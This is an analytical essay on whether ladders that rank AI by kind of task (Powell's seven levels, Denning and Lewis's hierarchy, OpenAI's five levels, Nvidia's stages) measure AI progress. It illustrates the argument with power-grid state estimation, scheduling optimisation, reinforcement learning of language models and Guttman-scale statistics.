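# Do capability levels based on kinds of task measure AI progress?

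## What it means to rank AI systems by kind of task

A capability ladder ranks artificial intelligence (AI) systems by level, where each level stands for a kind of task. A system on a low level might only recognise what a camera shows it. Systems higher up might forecast, choose between actions, or come up with something nobody had thought of. An ordinary test score, by contrast, counts right answers without indicating what kind of work produced them.

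Engineers, companies and forecasters have all drawn up ladders that rank AI systems by kind of task. *The 7 levels of AI* (Powell, 2026) sorts systems by the mathematics of the problems they solve. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used five levels that start with chatbots and end with AI that can do the work of an organisation. People mostly want to use a ladder not only to group systems but also to predict what AI will be able to do next and to judge how far off we are from general AI, meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. A ladder can be good for one of these purposes and useless for another.

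### Four operations on an electricity grid

Most of the tasks on these ladders can be reduced to four operations that a system performs with information: estimating a state, predicting, optimising and generating. Running an electricity grid requires all four. In the United States, more than 60 organisations called balancing authorities match electricity supply to demand in their own areas, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *How it Works*. If supply falls short, the grid's frequency drops, which can wreck equipment and cause long blackouts.

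State estimation means working out how things are now from incomplete or noisy observations. In AI the main case is perception, such as telling from a photograph what objects are in a room. On a grid, the unknowns are the voltages across the network, and the evidence is a set of meter readings that all contain some error. Fred Schweppe and his team first put the problem into mathematical form in 1969, according to EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry. *Disciplined Nonlinear Programming* (2026) sets it up as weighted least squares. Call the reading of meter i zᵢ and its typical error σᵢ. Let hᵢ(v, θ) be the reading that meter would give, with no error, if the network had voltage magnitudes v and phase angles θ. The estimate is whichever v and θ make this sum smallest:

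Σᵢ ((zᵢ − hᵢ(v, θ)) / σᵢ)²

Dividing by σᵢ gives more weight to the more accurate meters. Suppose two meters measure the same flow, one reading 100 with a typical error of 1 and the other reading 106 with a typical error of 2. The best estimate is 101.2, much closer to the more accurate reading. OpenEI's *OEDI SI/Use Cases/Distribution System State Estimation* points out that the method can filter out errors only if there are more readings than unknowns, a surplus that engineers call redundancy.

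A control room that loses its estimate of the grid's state can also lose the tools that depend on it. On 14 August 2003 the state estimator at MISO, which coordinated part of the Midwestern grid, was effectively out of service from 12:15 until 16:04. About two minutes after 16:04, a cascade of failures began that blacked out much of the north-east. Without the estimator, MISO could not simulate whether the grid would survive the loss of another line or plant, so it could not give early warning. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the source of this account, puts more of the blame on computer failures at an Ohio utility and on power lines that touched trees. It also mentions that some control areas had no state estimator, so a grid can run without one, though less safely.

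Prediction means estimating an outcome not yet observed. Grid operators, for example, forecast the next day's demand from the weather, past consumption, people's habits and the state of the economy. They then use the forecast for optimisation, which means choosing the best of a specified set of actions by a stated measure. Here the actions are the possible schedules of which plants run in which hours, and the measure is cost. The schedule also has to respect physical limits: how fast each plant can change its output, the most and least it can produce, and how long it must stay on once started. Demand never quite matches the forecast, so operators optimise again during the day.

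Idea generation means proposing an option, hypothesis or method that was not in the set the system was given. For example, suppose the operator's list of actions contains only power plants, and someone suggests paying customers to use less electricity at six in the evening. An optimiser working from that list could not have chosen this.

Paying customers to cut demand is no longer a new idea. The U.S. Department of Energy describes it as a normal part of capacity markets, where operators secure supply in advance, and of the response to grid emergencies. An AI system that remembered it from a textbook would pass a test of idea generation that compared its suggestions with one operator's list, but would fail a test that compared them with everything engineers already know. Anyone who reports that an AI has had a new idea therefore has to say what it was new compared with.

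The boundaries between operations are also less clear than their names suggest. State estimation on a grid and training a neural network are both minimisation problems, so both involve optimisation. Powell reasonably distinguishes optimisation models by where the objective comes from. Fitting a model always means reducing the distance between the model and some data, whereas in an optimisation model an analyst has to state what counts as good and what the constraints are. By that test, the state estimator fits a model and the plant scheduler optimises, even though they run similar algorithms. But the choice of rule can change a system's level. A neural network trained to copy schedules drawn up by experienced operators picks plants, so anyone sorting by output would put it with the optimisers. Powell's rule puts it with the machine learning models, because it was only fitted to data.

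### Two meanings of "generation"

People use "generation" to mean either idea generation or output generation. Output generation means producing text, images, speech or movement, whether or not the content is new. A language model that turns tomorrow's plant schedule into a readable memo generates output, but it doesn't add to the list of measures the plant could take. If a search program prints one line naming a measure missing from that list, it has generated an idea with almost no output.

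Powell conflates words with ideas in arguing that the apparent creativity of language models is "nothing more than randomization among patterns found in the training dataset". On this view, the models always produce words and phrases that were in their training data. Even if that were true of the phrases, the ideas could still be new. Every word in "pay customers to use less at six" was in common use long before anyone proposed the idea. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and take fluent writing as a sign that a system has ideas.

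### Sorting, order and timing

People can use a ladder of capability levels to make three separate claims. The sorting claim is that the levels group systems well, meaning that systems on the same level are alike in ways that matter and a clear rule assigns each system to its level. The order claim is that AI reaches the levels in sequence. The timing claim is that reaching a particular level helps predict when general AI will arrive.

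Levels can classify systems well without ranking them. The best-known numbered levels in technology, those for self-driving cars, are officially unranked. SAE International, an engineering body that writes standards for vehicles, defines six, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 3, the system drives but a person must take over when asked. At Level 4, the system handles its own failures, within set conditions. SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014) says the levels "imply no particular order of market introduction", and SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the full standard, calls them "Nominal, Rather than Ordinal". For example, airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

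Something similar has happened with language models. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) tested a prediction, made before scoring, that three behaviours would emerge in a fixed order: safe handling of risky requests, then restraint in giving advice, then emotional sensitivity. The prediction failed. In Google's Gemini 2.5 family, emotional sensitivity came before restraint. Safe handling never showed the expected jump in any of the four closed model families, probably because even the smallest models had already learned to refuse. These are styles of behaviour, not operations, so the result doesn't directly show whether prediction comes before optimisation, but it does show that sensible-looking categories can come in a different order in different model families.

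Even if AI reaches the levels in order, that order doesn't show when it will reach the next one. If AI had mastered state estimation in 1970, prediction in 1975 and optimisation in 2005, it would have followed the ranking exactly, but the next level could still be five years away or thirty. Nor would the order show that general AI comes soon after the top level.

The order claim depends on sorting, since nobody can put levels in sequence without being able to tell them apart. But the timing claim could be true even if the order claim were false. If idea generation were a good sign that general AI was near, it would remain one even if the lower levels had arrived out of order. However, general AI has never arrived, so there are no past cases from which to measure the gap between idea generation and general AI.

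### What the numbers on a ladder can mean

What we can infer from a level's number depends on the kind of scale. If the levels are named categories, the number is only a label, as with bus routes, where route 40 is not more of anything than route 20. If the levels are ordered, a higher number means more of whatever is being ranked, but the sizes of the steps are unknown, as with "mild, medium, hot" on a menu.

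A cumulative scale, also called a Guttman scale after the social scientist Louis Guttman, is stricter because passing any level implies passing all the lower ones. School arithmetic comes close, since a pupil who can do long division can nearly always multiply and add as well. If a pupil fits this pattern, a teacher can work out from their level alone which tests they passed and failed. Many ordered levels lack this property, including military ranks, since a general may be bad at a sergeant's job.

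An interval scale has equal steps. On a thermometer, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 20 to 30. Saying that AI climbs "one level every two years" makes sense only if the steps between levels are equal, so the step sizes matter to anyone who uses such a rate to predict when general AI will arrive.

The order claim is about history, while a cumulative scale is about which abilities occur together in the same system, so one can hold without the other. AI researchers could have mastered the four operations in the claimed order but built a separate program for each. A plant scheduler that cannot read a meter would then break the cumulative pattern but not the historical one.

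To check for a cumulative scale, list the systems in rows and the levels in columns, mark each pass with a 1 and each failure with a 0, and count the entries that break the pattern. The coefficient of reproducibility is then

1 − errors / (systems × levels)

Here is an invented table of five systems. System E reads the meters and picks the cheapest plants to meet current demand, but makes no forecast.

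| System | State estimation | Prediction | Optimisation | Idea generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Systems A to D fit perfectly. E skips a level, but it would fit if its 0 for prediction were a 1. The table therefore has one error in 20 entries, which gives a coefficient of 1 − 1/20 = 0.95 and passes the usual benchmark of 0.90.

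It passes by a smaller margin when errors are counted another way. Linacre (2000), in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, explains that Guttman arranged the table to minimise errors, whereas some statistical packages treat all rows with the same total alike. E has two passes, so under the packages' method its row should match those of A and B. Instead, E passes optimisation but not prediction, which counts as two errors and lowers the coefficient to 0.90.

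The coefficient can also be high partly because most answers to each question are the same. In *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, a teaching sheet from California State University, Northridge, ten people answer five questions with five errors, which gives 0.90. But guessing the most common answer to each question would already get 0.60 of the entries right. In the invented table this baseline is 0.80, because every system can estimate a state and nearly all of them can predict. The coefficient of scalability corrects for the baseline by dividing the improvement over it by the largest improvement possible. This gives 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 with one error and 0.10/0.20 = 0.50 with two. The customary threshold is about 0.60, so the five systems form a cumulative scale under the convention that counts one error, but not under the one that counts two.

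The choice of systems also affects the coefficient of reproducibility. In simulations, Linacre found that the coefficient hardly depends on the number of people or questions, but does depend on how widely they are spread out. A table that ran from thermostats to the strongest language models would therefore tend to look cumulative whether or not the systems in between fit the order. Linacre thinks such coefficients are of little use for checking data. They can still show how often a proposed order fails, provided the counting rule and the choice of systems are disclosed.

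### How well and how widely

The timing claim also depends on how general AI is defined, and people disagree about that. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of an online essay on AI policy, defines "full" artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts, and can also learn new skills and apply them in new fields. No single person can do that. The essay uses weaker labels for systems that perform a broad range of tasks at an average or expert human level. It also cites leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI by revenue rather than ability, as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion.

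All the definitions by ability combine how well a system performs with how many kinds of task it covers. A chess program beats every human at just one task, while a general-purpose chatbot may handle thousands of tasks but be mediocre at many of them. Keep the Future Human adds that "human level" is hard to define, because people differ enormously and AI can be far above them in one ability and well below them in another. This is a reason to record an ability profile, a set of separate scores with no order among the abilities.

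A ranking by operations leaves both of these out unless somebody adds them. Self-driving levels have the same gap. SAE International acknowledges that the part a system plays in driving is independent of the range of conditions it can handle, and that its standard combines the two into one set of numbers "for simplicity". As a result, an airport shuttle can outrank a car that can drive itself on a wet motorway. Similarly, a program that proposed excellent new measures for balancing a power grid, but could do nothing else, would reach the top level of a ranking by operations while being far from general AI.

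## Ladders built on the mathematics of each task

Ranking AI by operation makes most sense if the operations differ in kind, so that no amount of improvement at one produces another. In his 2024 essay *If You Want to Know What AI Does*, Warren Powell argues in mathematical terms that they do. Powell taught at Princeton for 39 years and is now chief innovation officer of Optimal Dynamics, which sells decision software to trucking firms. His test is to look at a system's objective function, the formula for the quantity the system minimizes or maximizes.

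### Three objective functions

Level 1 of Powell's seven covers rules that people write by hand, such as "if the frequency falls below this value, disconnect these neighbourhoods". It has no objective function. A lot of software still uses such rules, but the number needed grows quickly. Powell's example is a diet rule for a male non-smoker over 60 with high blood sugar and no diabetic parents. Someone has to write another rule for every other combination of these traits.

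Levels 2 to 4 fit a function to data. Suppose a grid operator has records of N past days. For day n, xⁿ is what the operator knew beforehand, such as the temperature forecast, and yⁿ is the demand that followed. The forecasting function f has adjustable numbers θ, and training looks for the θ that brings the forecasts closest to the records:

min over θ of (1/N) Σₙ (yⁿ − f(xⁿ|θ))²

If demand was 800 megawatts on a 20 °C day and 1,000 megawatts on a 30 °C day, a straight line fits both days exactly and forecasts 900 megawatts for a 25 °C day.

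Powell puts simple models like this line at level 2. Level 3 is pattern recognition with deep neural networks, where x might be a photograph of a power line and y the label "damaged". Level 4 is large language models, where x is a sequence of words and y is the next word. For language models, the error depends on the probability the model gave to the right word, but the aim is still to match the data. By Powell's own test, levels 2, 3 and 4 are one level. He separates them because the networks get much bigger, from at most hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers for images to over a trillion for language, and because the patterns get more complex, but these are differences of degree.

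Level 5 is deterministic optimisation, which means choosing the best decision when nothing is uncertain. The standard form is a linear program:

min over x of cᵀx, subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0

Here x lists how much each plant produces, c lists what each plant charges per megawatt-hour, and cᵀx is the total bill. The constraints are the physical limits and the requirement that supply equals demand. If plant A charges $20 and can produce 600 megawatts, plant B charges $50 and can produce 500, and forecast demand is 900, the solution is to take 600 megawatts from A and 300 from B, which costs $27,000 an hour. It is easy to prove that no schedule is cheaper, because A is the cheaper plant and is already at its limit.

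Level 6 covers sequential decisions, where an operator decides, learns something new, decides again, and so on. *The universal modeling framework*, a page on Powell's website, distinguishes it from level 5 by what the search is for. Level 5 looks for the best decision, and level 6 looks for the best policy, meaning a method for choosing decisions. In slightly simplified notation:

min over π of E[ Σₜ C(Sₜ, π(Sₜ)) ]

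Sₜ is everything the operator knows at time t, the policy π turns that into a decision, C is the cost, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The model also needs a transition function, which gives the next state from the current state, the decision and any new information.

Suppose tomorrow's demand is equally likely to be 800, 900 or 1,000 megawatts. The operator must book plants A and B tonight, pay for whatever it books, and cover any shortfall from a fast turbine at $200 per megawatt-hour. Booking the forecast 900 megawatts costs $27,000, plus a one-in-three chance of having to buy 100 megawatt-hours from the turbine, for an average of about $33,700. Booking 1,000 always costs $32,000. The level 5 answer is best if the forecast is right, but the operator does better on average with the policy "book the forecast plus 100".

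Powell divides all methods for making sequential decisions into four classes. That policy belongs to the class that adjusts an ordinary optimisation to cope with uncertainty. An operator with a battery could use any of the other three: follow a fixed rule, such as charging whenever power costs less than $30; put a money value on the charge left for later; or plan the next 24 hours, act on the first hour and then plan again. Powell's *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* (2020) cites an energy storage study in which any of the four could perform best, depending on the data. The class that contains fixed rules also contains every function used in machine learning, including neural networks. So a neural network can be at level 6 if somebody tunes it to cut costs rather than to match past data.

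### How different are they?

The three formulas need different inputs. Fitting needs past examples with the right answers. A linear program needs only costs and limits. The search for a policy also needs a description of how the grid changes over time and what might surprise the operator. Someone has to state the goal, because even a very large dataset won't contain it otherwise.

Suppose a carbon tax raises plant A's price from $20 to $60. Someone changes one number in the linear program's objective, and the best schedule becomes 500 from B and 400 from A. A network trained to copy ten years of schedules would keep favouring A until it had new examples to copy. An article from Bocconi University adds that when resources are scarce, decisions have to be feasible, and often provably the best, rather than just plausible.

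Powell overstates the contrast when he describes levels 1 to 4 as making computers behave like humans, and levels 5 and 6 as the only ones where machines can beat people. The demand forecast above is trained on meter readings rather than human forecasts, so it can easily be more accurate than the people who used to make the forecasts. A fitted model is limited by whatever produced its data, which need not be a person.

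### Level 7 before and after March 2026

In September 2024 Powell called level 7 "Science fiction" and put four abilities in it: making sense of a poorly defined problem, creativity, judgment and reasoning. He distinguished creativity from optimisation by saying it is needed when there is a measure of success but no list of possible decisions, as when we want fewer deaths from COVID but have no defined set of actions to choose from. He says a new type of decision is what we call an "idea". On the power grid, paying customers to use less was once an idea in this sense.

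This definition is useful, but it depends on what counts as a list. Level 6 already requires a search over policies, a set too large for anyone to write out. A mathematical proof is a string of symbols, so an AI system that proves a new theorem has in a sense picked one string from the set of all strings. If a rule for generating every option counts as a list, almost nothing is creative. Powell refers to decisions that are "clearly articulated", which suggests that somebody must have described them. Read that way, the definition is much closer to what people normally mean by having an idea.

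In March 2026 Powell reassigned the number 7 to large language models combined with optimisation. On a power grid, a language model might read the maintenance reports and find that a plant will be shut on Tuesday. The optimiser would then draw up a new schedule, and the language model would explain it to the control room. Powell had rated language models much lower in a July 2025 talk at Toyota, *From the real world to digital automation*, comparing them to windscreen washers and sequential decision problems to engines.

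Powell still calls creativity and judgment "science fiction" in the new version, but he no longer gives them a level. In 2024 he gave technical reasons for this view and said he could see no economic case for building machines with these abilities. He now says that machines will never be able to set goals or come up with creative initiatives to promote those goals, which is a much stronger claim, and he offers little support for it.

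News that AI had reached level 7 would therefore have been astonishing in 2024, but it would be unremarkable now. Optimal Dynamics already calls systems at the new level 7 "decision-native agentic systems". This level also has no objective function of its own, because it combines tools from lower levels. Powell's entry for level 4 still assigns the capabilities of artificial general intelligence to level 7, as the old definition did.

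### Denning and Lewis's learning hierarchy

The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis proposed a different ladder in *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019). They rank machines by what they can learn, so that machines at a higher level can learn functions that machines at a lower level cannot.

| Level | Name | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automation | Thermostat, autopilot |
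| 1 | Rule-based systems | Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| 2 | Supervised learning | Neural network that puts names to faces |
| 3 | Unsupervised learning | AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing itself |
| 4 | Multiagent interactions | Many programs sharing a "blackboard"; teams of people and computers |
| 5 | Creative AI | None in 2019 |
| 6 | Aspirational AI | None in 2019 |

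The criterion sounds precise, and it avoids having to define intelligence. But it runs into a well-known result, the universal approximation theorem, one version of which George Cybenko proved in 1989. Take any continuous function g on a closed, bounded region, and any margin of error ε, however small. Then some neural network with a single hidden layer stays within ε of g everywhere in that region:

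|g(x) − Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)| < ε

Here σ is a fixed S-shaped curve, a, w and b are the network's adjustable numbers, and the sum runs over its hidden units. There are finitely many chess positions, and each can be written as a list of numbers, so some level 2 network could choose the same move as AlphaZero in every position. If "cannot learn" means "cannot represent", then level 3 is no higher than level 2.

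*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) provides practical evidence too. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a large language model by trial and error, then trained smaller models on its output. The smaller models became strong reasoners through supervised learning alone. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models trained to copy a stronger teacher could often solve problems they could not solve before.

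Denning and Lewis have a good reply: representing a function is different from learning it. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that the network will be small enough to build. Supervised learning also needs an existing source of right answers. Nobody could have labelled chess positions with AlphaZero's moves before AlphaZero existed, and DeepSeek's small models needed the large one to copy. This justifies the step from level 2 to level 3, but the ladder then ranks machines by where their training signal comes from, not by how powerful they are. The same network would be at level 2 while copying a teacher and at level 3 while playing against itself.

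The reply doesn't help at level 4. One computer can simulate a thousand agents by running each in turn, so it can learn whatever they learn together, only more slowly. Denning and Lewis would need a proof that one level can do what another cannot, similar to the one for Judea Pearl's levels of causal reasoning, and they don't give one.

Denning and Lewis also draw the "tantalizing" conclusion that human intelligence is not computable. In computer science, this means that no program could do the job, however long it ran. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Denning and Lewis argue instead that no machine had reached levels 5 and 6, and that creativity and general intelligence depend on social life and shared language. The claim about levels 5 and 6 was about the machines of 2019. The claim about social life and language, if true, might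 mean that a machine cut off from people would lack something it needs. But that is a shortage of input, and a machine that talks to millions of people doesn't obviously have that shortage.

A ladder's levels can also be based on what a system keeps track of. In *The four types of AI* (2016), Arend Hintze starts with reactive machines, which respond only to the present moment, and machines with limited memory, such as self-driving cars that watch other cars over time. His other two types, which did not exist yet, are machines with a theory of mind, which understand that others have thoughts and feelings, and self-aware machines. Deep Blue is his "perfect example" of the lowest type. Denning and Lewis put it one step from the bottom, and Powell credits level 6 methods for chess programs that beat experts. The three ladders place Deep Blue differently because they measure different things,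 so a system's level means little unless we know which ladder it is on.

### One system, several levels

A more general problem is that these ladders sort techniques, while a single system may use several. DeepSeek's R1 learned to predict text, which is level 4 on Powell's ladder. It then learned by imitating example conversations, then by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), and then repeated both steps. If each system took the level of its most advanced technique, most leading language models would be at level 6 or 7, and the ladder would no longer distinguish them.

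Powell's formulas work better as a way to sort problems. He describes asking an early ChatGPT for the shortest route from his house to the airport and getting fluent directions along streets that didn't connect. Later, its answer was to use a navigation system, which he counts as level 5. Finding the shortest route is a level 5 problem whatever solves it, including a language model that writes and runs its own route-finding program. An engineer who knows what kind of problem it is knows what conditions a good answer must meet, but the kind of problem doesn't limit which systems can solve it.

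### Do language models only imitate?

Powell does think there is such a limit. He writes that a neural network is "unable to pursue any objective other than matching the training dataset", and that language models therefore cannot reason. That was a fair account of how they learn from text in the first place. It is wrong about reinforcement learning on checked outcomes, which developers now use widely to train models in mathematics and programming. Yue and colleagues write its objective as

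max over θ of E[r]

where the model, with adjustable numbers θ, writes an answer to a problem, and the reward r is 1 if an automatic check finds the answer correct and 0 if not. In Powell's terms, the text so far is the state, each new word is a decision, and the model is the policy. No example shows the model which words to write. The developer has chosen a goal and searches for a policy that achieves it on average, which is level 6.

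DeepSeek did this with R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. It took a model that had learned only to predict text and gave it no worked solutions to copy. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded correct answers and the required format. Training then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and we ignore the format reward, each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

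Models can even optimize for a reward without further training. In *A Theory on How LLMs Make Decisions*, Shangtong Zhang describes how a model can improve on its earlier attempts at a puzzle when it is given those attempts and their scores. One puzzle is to make 24 from 4, 4, 6 and 8, and one answer is (6 − 4) × (4 + 8).

Powell could point out that models often fail to act on what they work out. The Decoder reported an experiment in which language models used a standard rule for weighing uncertain options and correctly identified the best action 87% of the time, but chose a different action in 58% of those cases. However, the researchers then tried to narrow the gap with reinforcement learning, so training on rewards might fix this weakness. Powell could also say that such training works best where a program can check the answer. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*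 contrasts mathematics and code with the subjective task of matching readers' preferences. That fits his view that levels 5 and 6 are for well-structured problems.

His best reply, I think he would agree, concerns where the abilities come from.

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that a model already produces, so perhaps it just makes the model's better imitations more frequent. Yue and colleagues tested this by counting the problems a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. The models trained on rewards solved more problems than the originals with one attempt, but the originals overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, leading by about 9% at 128 attempts on one mathematics benchmark.

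Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that the training changes few choices. On 120 AIME problems, it raised a small model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original model write the answers, and substituted the trained model's preferred word (or part of a word) only where the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. But a few substitutions can redirect everything that follows, and these substitutions nearly doubled the average length of the answers.

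Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* why a model learns nothing from the hardest problems. If all its answers are wrong, their rewards all equal the group mean, so every advantage is zero and there is nothing to reinforce. In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. When they first showed the models a teacher's solutions to a few problems at the edge of their ability, the share rose to 9.8 points above the original models'. The models gained the new abilities with the help of imitation, much as Powell would expect.

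These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they don't reveal a limit on reinforcement learning in general, since AlphaZero learned without human games to imitate. They are also a poor defence of Powell's claim that language models cannot choose the best from a set of options, because a model that learns to pick out its good answers and give them reliably is doing something very close to optimisation. Powell's reply is a better argument against the claim that such a model has learned to produce ideas it could not already produce.

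## Ladders used as company roadmaps

OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia have also ranked AI by kind of task, but mainly to plan and explain what they want to build. They distinguish levels by what someone could use the system for, such as holding a conversation or getting a job done, rather than by formulas.

### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI presented five levels to its employees at a company meeting in July 2024. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*, executives and other senior leaders had put the levels together, considered them a work in progress, and planned to share them with investors.

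| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Conversation in ordinary language |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solving basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Taking actions for a user over several days |
| 4 | Innovators | Aiding invention, or coming up with innovations |
| 5 | Organisations | Doing the work of an organisation |

The executives said that OpenAI was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. Outsiders could not check this, because the levels as reported had no tests or pass marks. Later that month the company wrote on X that it was developing the levels to help "categorize and track AI progress", according to Fanatical Futurist (2024). The sorting claim is enough to categorise systems, but tracking progress also requires the order claim.

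Level 4 has two versions in the table because the reports differ. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) quotes a company document that describes "AI that can aid in invention", whereas Bloomberg describes AI that comes up with innovations itself. A program that searches old patents for an engineer would fit the first version but not Bloomberg's, which requires the AI to generate ideas.

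None of OpenAI's five levels is named artificial general intelligence (AGI). Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether AGI would come at Level 4, Level 5 or some future Level 6. She added that the answer mattered financially because Microsoft's licence covered only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. The Decoder matched Level 5 to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was happy to leave the question open. He said in January 2025 that you could find people who would call each of the five levels AGI, and that he hoped the levels would give "more specific grounding on where we are", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*.

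### What OpenAI has said since

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) reported Altman saying that o1 brought the company to the beginning of Level 2, and that Level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly". Nine months later, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that agents able to do "real cognitive work" had arrived. He expected systems with novel insights in 2026 and thought useful robots might follow in 2027. Agents followed by insights is the order of Levels 3 and 4 on OpenAI's ladder, though he didn't mention the level numbers. The ladder has no level for robots.

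Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, was still using the levels in August 2025. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Mark Chen on GPT-5's reasoning leap, tool use* (2025), he described the top level as a collection of specialised agents working towards shared goals, like a company's staff. He considered this more tractable than scaling up a single large model, and OpenAI was already exploring it. He acknowledged that the models were not yet building new scientific theories. If Level 4 requires that ability, OpenAI was working on Level 5 before it had reached Level 4.

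OpenAI seems to have dropped the levels from its major public statements since then. They don't appear in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) or in *Research acceleration* (2026), its detailed account of how far AI has taken over the company's research. They are also absent from its June 2026 plan, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), which uses "third phase" to mean a phase of the company's business.

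OpenAI's main technical goal is now an automated AI researcher. In *Research acceleration*, it announced that it had met the goal it set in autumn 2025 of building a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have the full researcher, which would set its own research questions, by March 2028 (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks data centres could eventually do the work of entire corporations (The Decoder), which is essentially Level 5.

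OpenAI's way of measuring progress has changed more. In 2025 it described AI moving from software tasks that take a person a few seconds to tasks that take more than an hour. In 2026 it also used a list from the research group Epoch AI to sort its agents' work into six kinds: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. These are parts of a research project, and none ranks above another. Agents did more of every kind in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what they produced.

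The 2026 evidence also doesn't fit the old levels well. In November 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make only "very small discoveries" in the following year, which proved too cautious. By June 2026 models were finding new theorems, and Chen said in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), an interview, that this was "no longer a surprise". New theorems count as Level 4 under either wording. Yet OpenAI's agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If Level 3 means working alone for several days, these agents had not clearly reached it, and Level 4 came first. If a Level 3 agent may ask for help along the way, the levels may have arrived in order.

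### Nvidia's four stages

In a March 2025 speech, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the history of AI as a series of four waves (Rev, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, 2025). Perception AI recognises images and speech. Generative AI turns one kind of data into another, such as text into pictures. Agentic AI reasons about a problem, makes a plan and acts on it, using tools such as websites. Physical AI, which robots need, accounts for friction, inertia and the fact that an object still exists when it is out of sight.

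The stages are not very stable. Two months earlier, Huang had gone straight from generative AI to physical AI, which he defined as AI that can "reason, plan and act", according to NVIDIA (2025). By March he had moved those three abilities to a separate agentic stage. The stages also overlap. In its summary of the following year's speech, NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) lists reasoning, agents and physical AI together as the work driving the company's development.

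Huang says each wave "opens up new market opportunities" for Nvidia. The waves also increase demand for its chips. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Huang estimated that a model that reasons step by step writes about ten times as many tokens and must write them ten times faster to keep the user from losing patience. Together, these increases require 100 times as much computing.

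This history has no stage for optimisation. Huang treats it as something nearly every industry already does, for example to plan flights, stock and drivers' routes, and Nvidia offers software that speeds it up. But Powell ranks optimisation above language models.

### Why companies use them

A ladder is easier to explain than a definition of general AI. According to Sun (2025), Altman said in November 2024 that asking whether a system is AGI had become "too coarse". Five levels give investors and the public more information than a yes or no. But people infer a lot from numbers. Because "three is less than four", one user Chen met had kept using OpenAI's GPT-4o and never tried o3, which is better at reasoning.

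Companies can also use a roadmap to decide where to invest. Chen says that people need to see a path to what they are building, and OpenAI reconsiders its priorities whenever it divides computing power among projects. But the research roadmap he describes is organised by training method: pretraining, reinforcement learning, and a final stage that includes alignment. OpenAI's staff may have learned from the five levels where the company was heading, but Chen's account gives little reason to think the levels determined how it divided computing power.

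The best argument for these ladders is that each product can build on the one before. Huang calls reasoning the foundation of agentic AI, and Altman said much the same about Levels 2 and 3. Simple arithmetic shows why they might be right. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of its jobs, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If better reasoning raises its accuracy to 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90%. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a modest improvement in reasoning can turn an unusable agent into one people would pay for.

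### Manheim's objection

David Manheim, who researches AI risk, argued that OpenAI's levels are five distinct applications rather than successive levels, and that AI could reach them in various orders. Plenty of people work independently for days but could not solve problems at the level of someone with a doctorate, so it isn't obvious why agents should come after reasoners. Plenty of organisations also run grocery stores, taxi companies or factories without employing anyone with a PhD, so an AI system might do the work of an organisation (Level 5) without being able to innovate (Level 4). Manheim also saw no way to tell whether AI would innovate before it could work alone for several days. He suspected that the levels were mostly marketing, to make OpenAI's progress look predictable.

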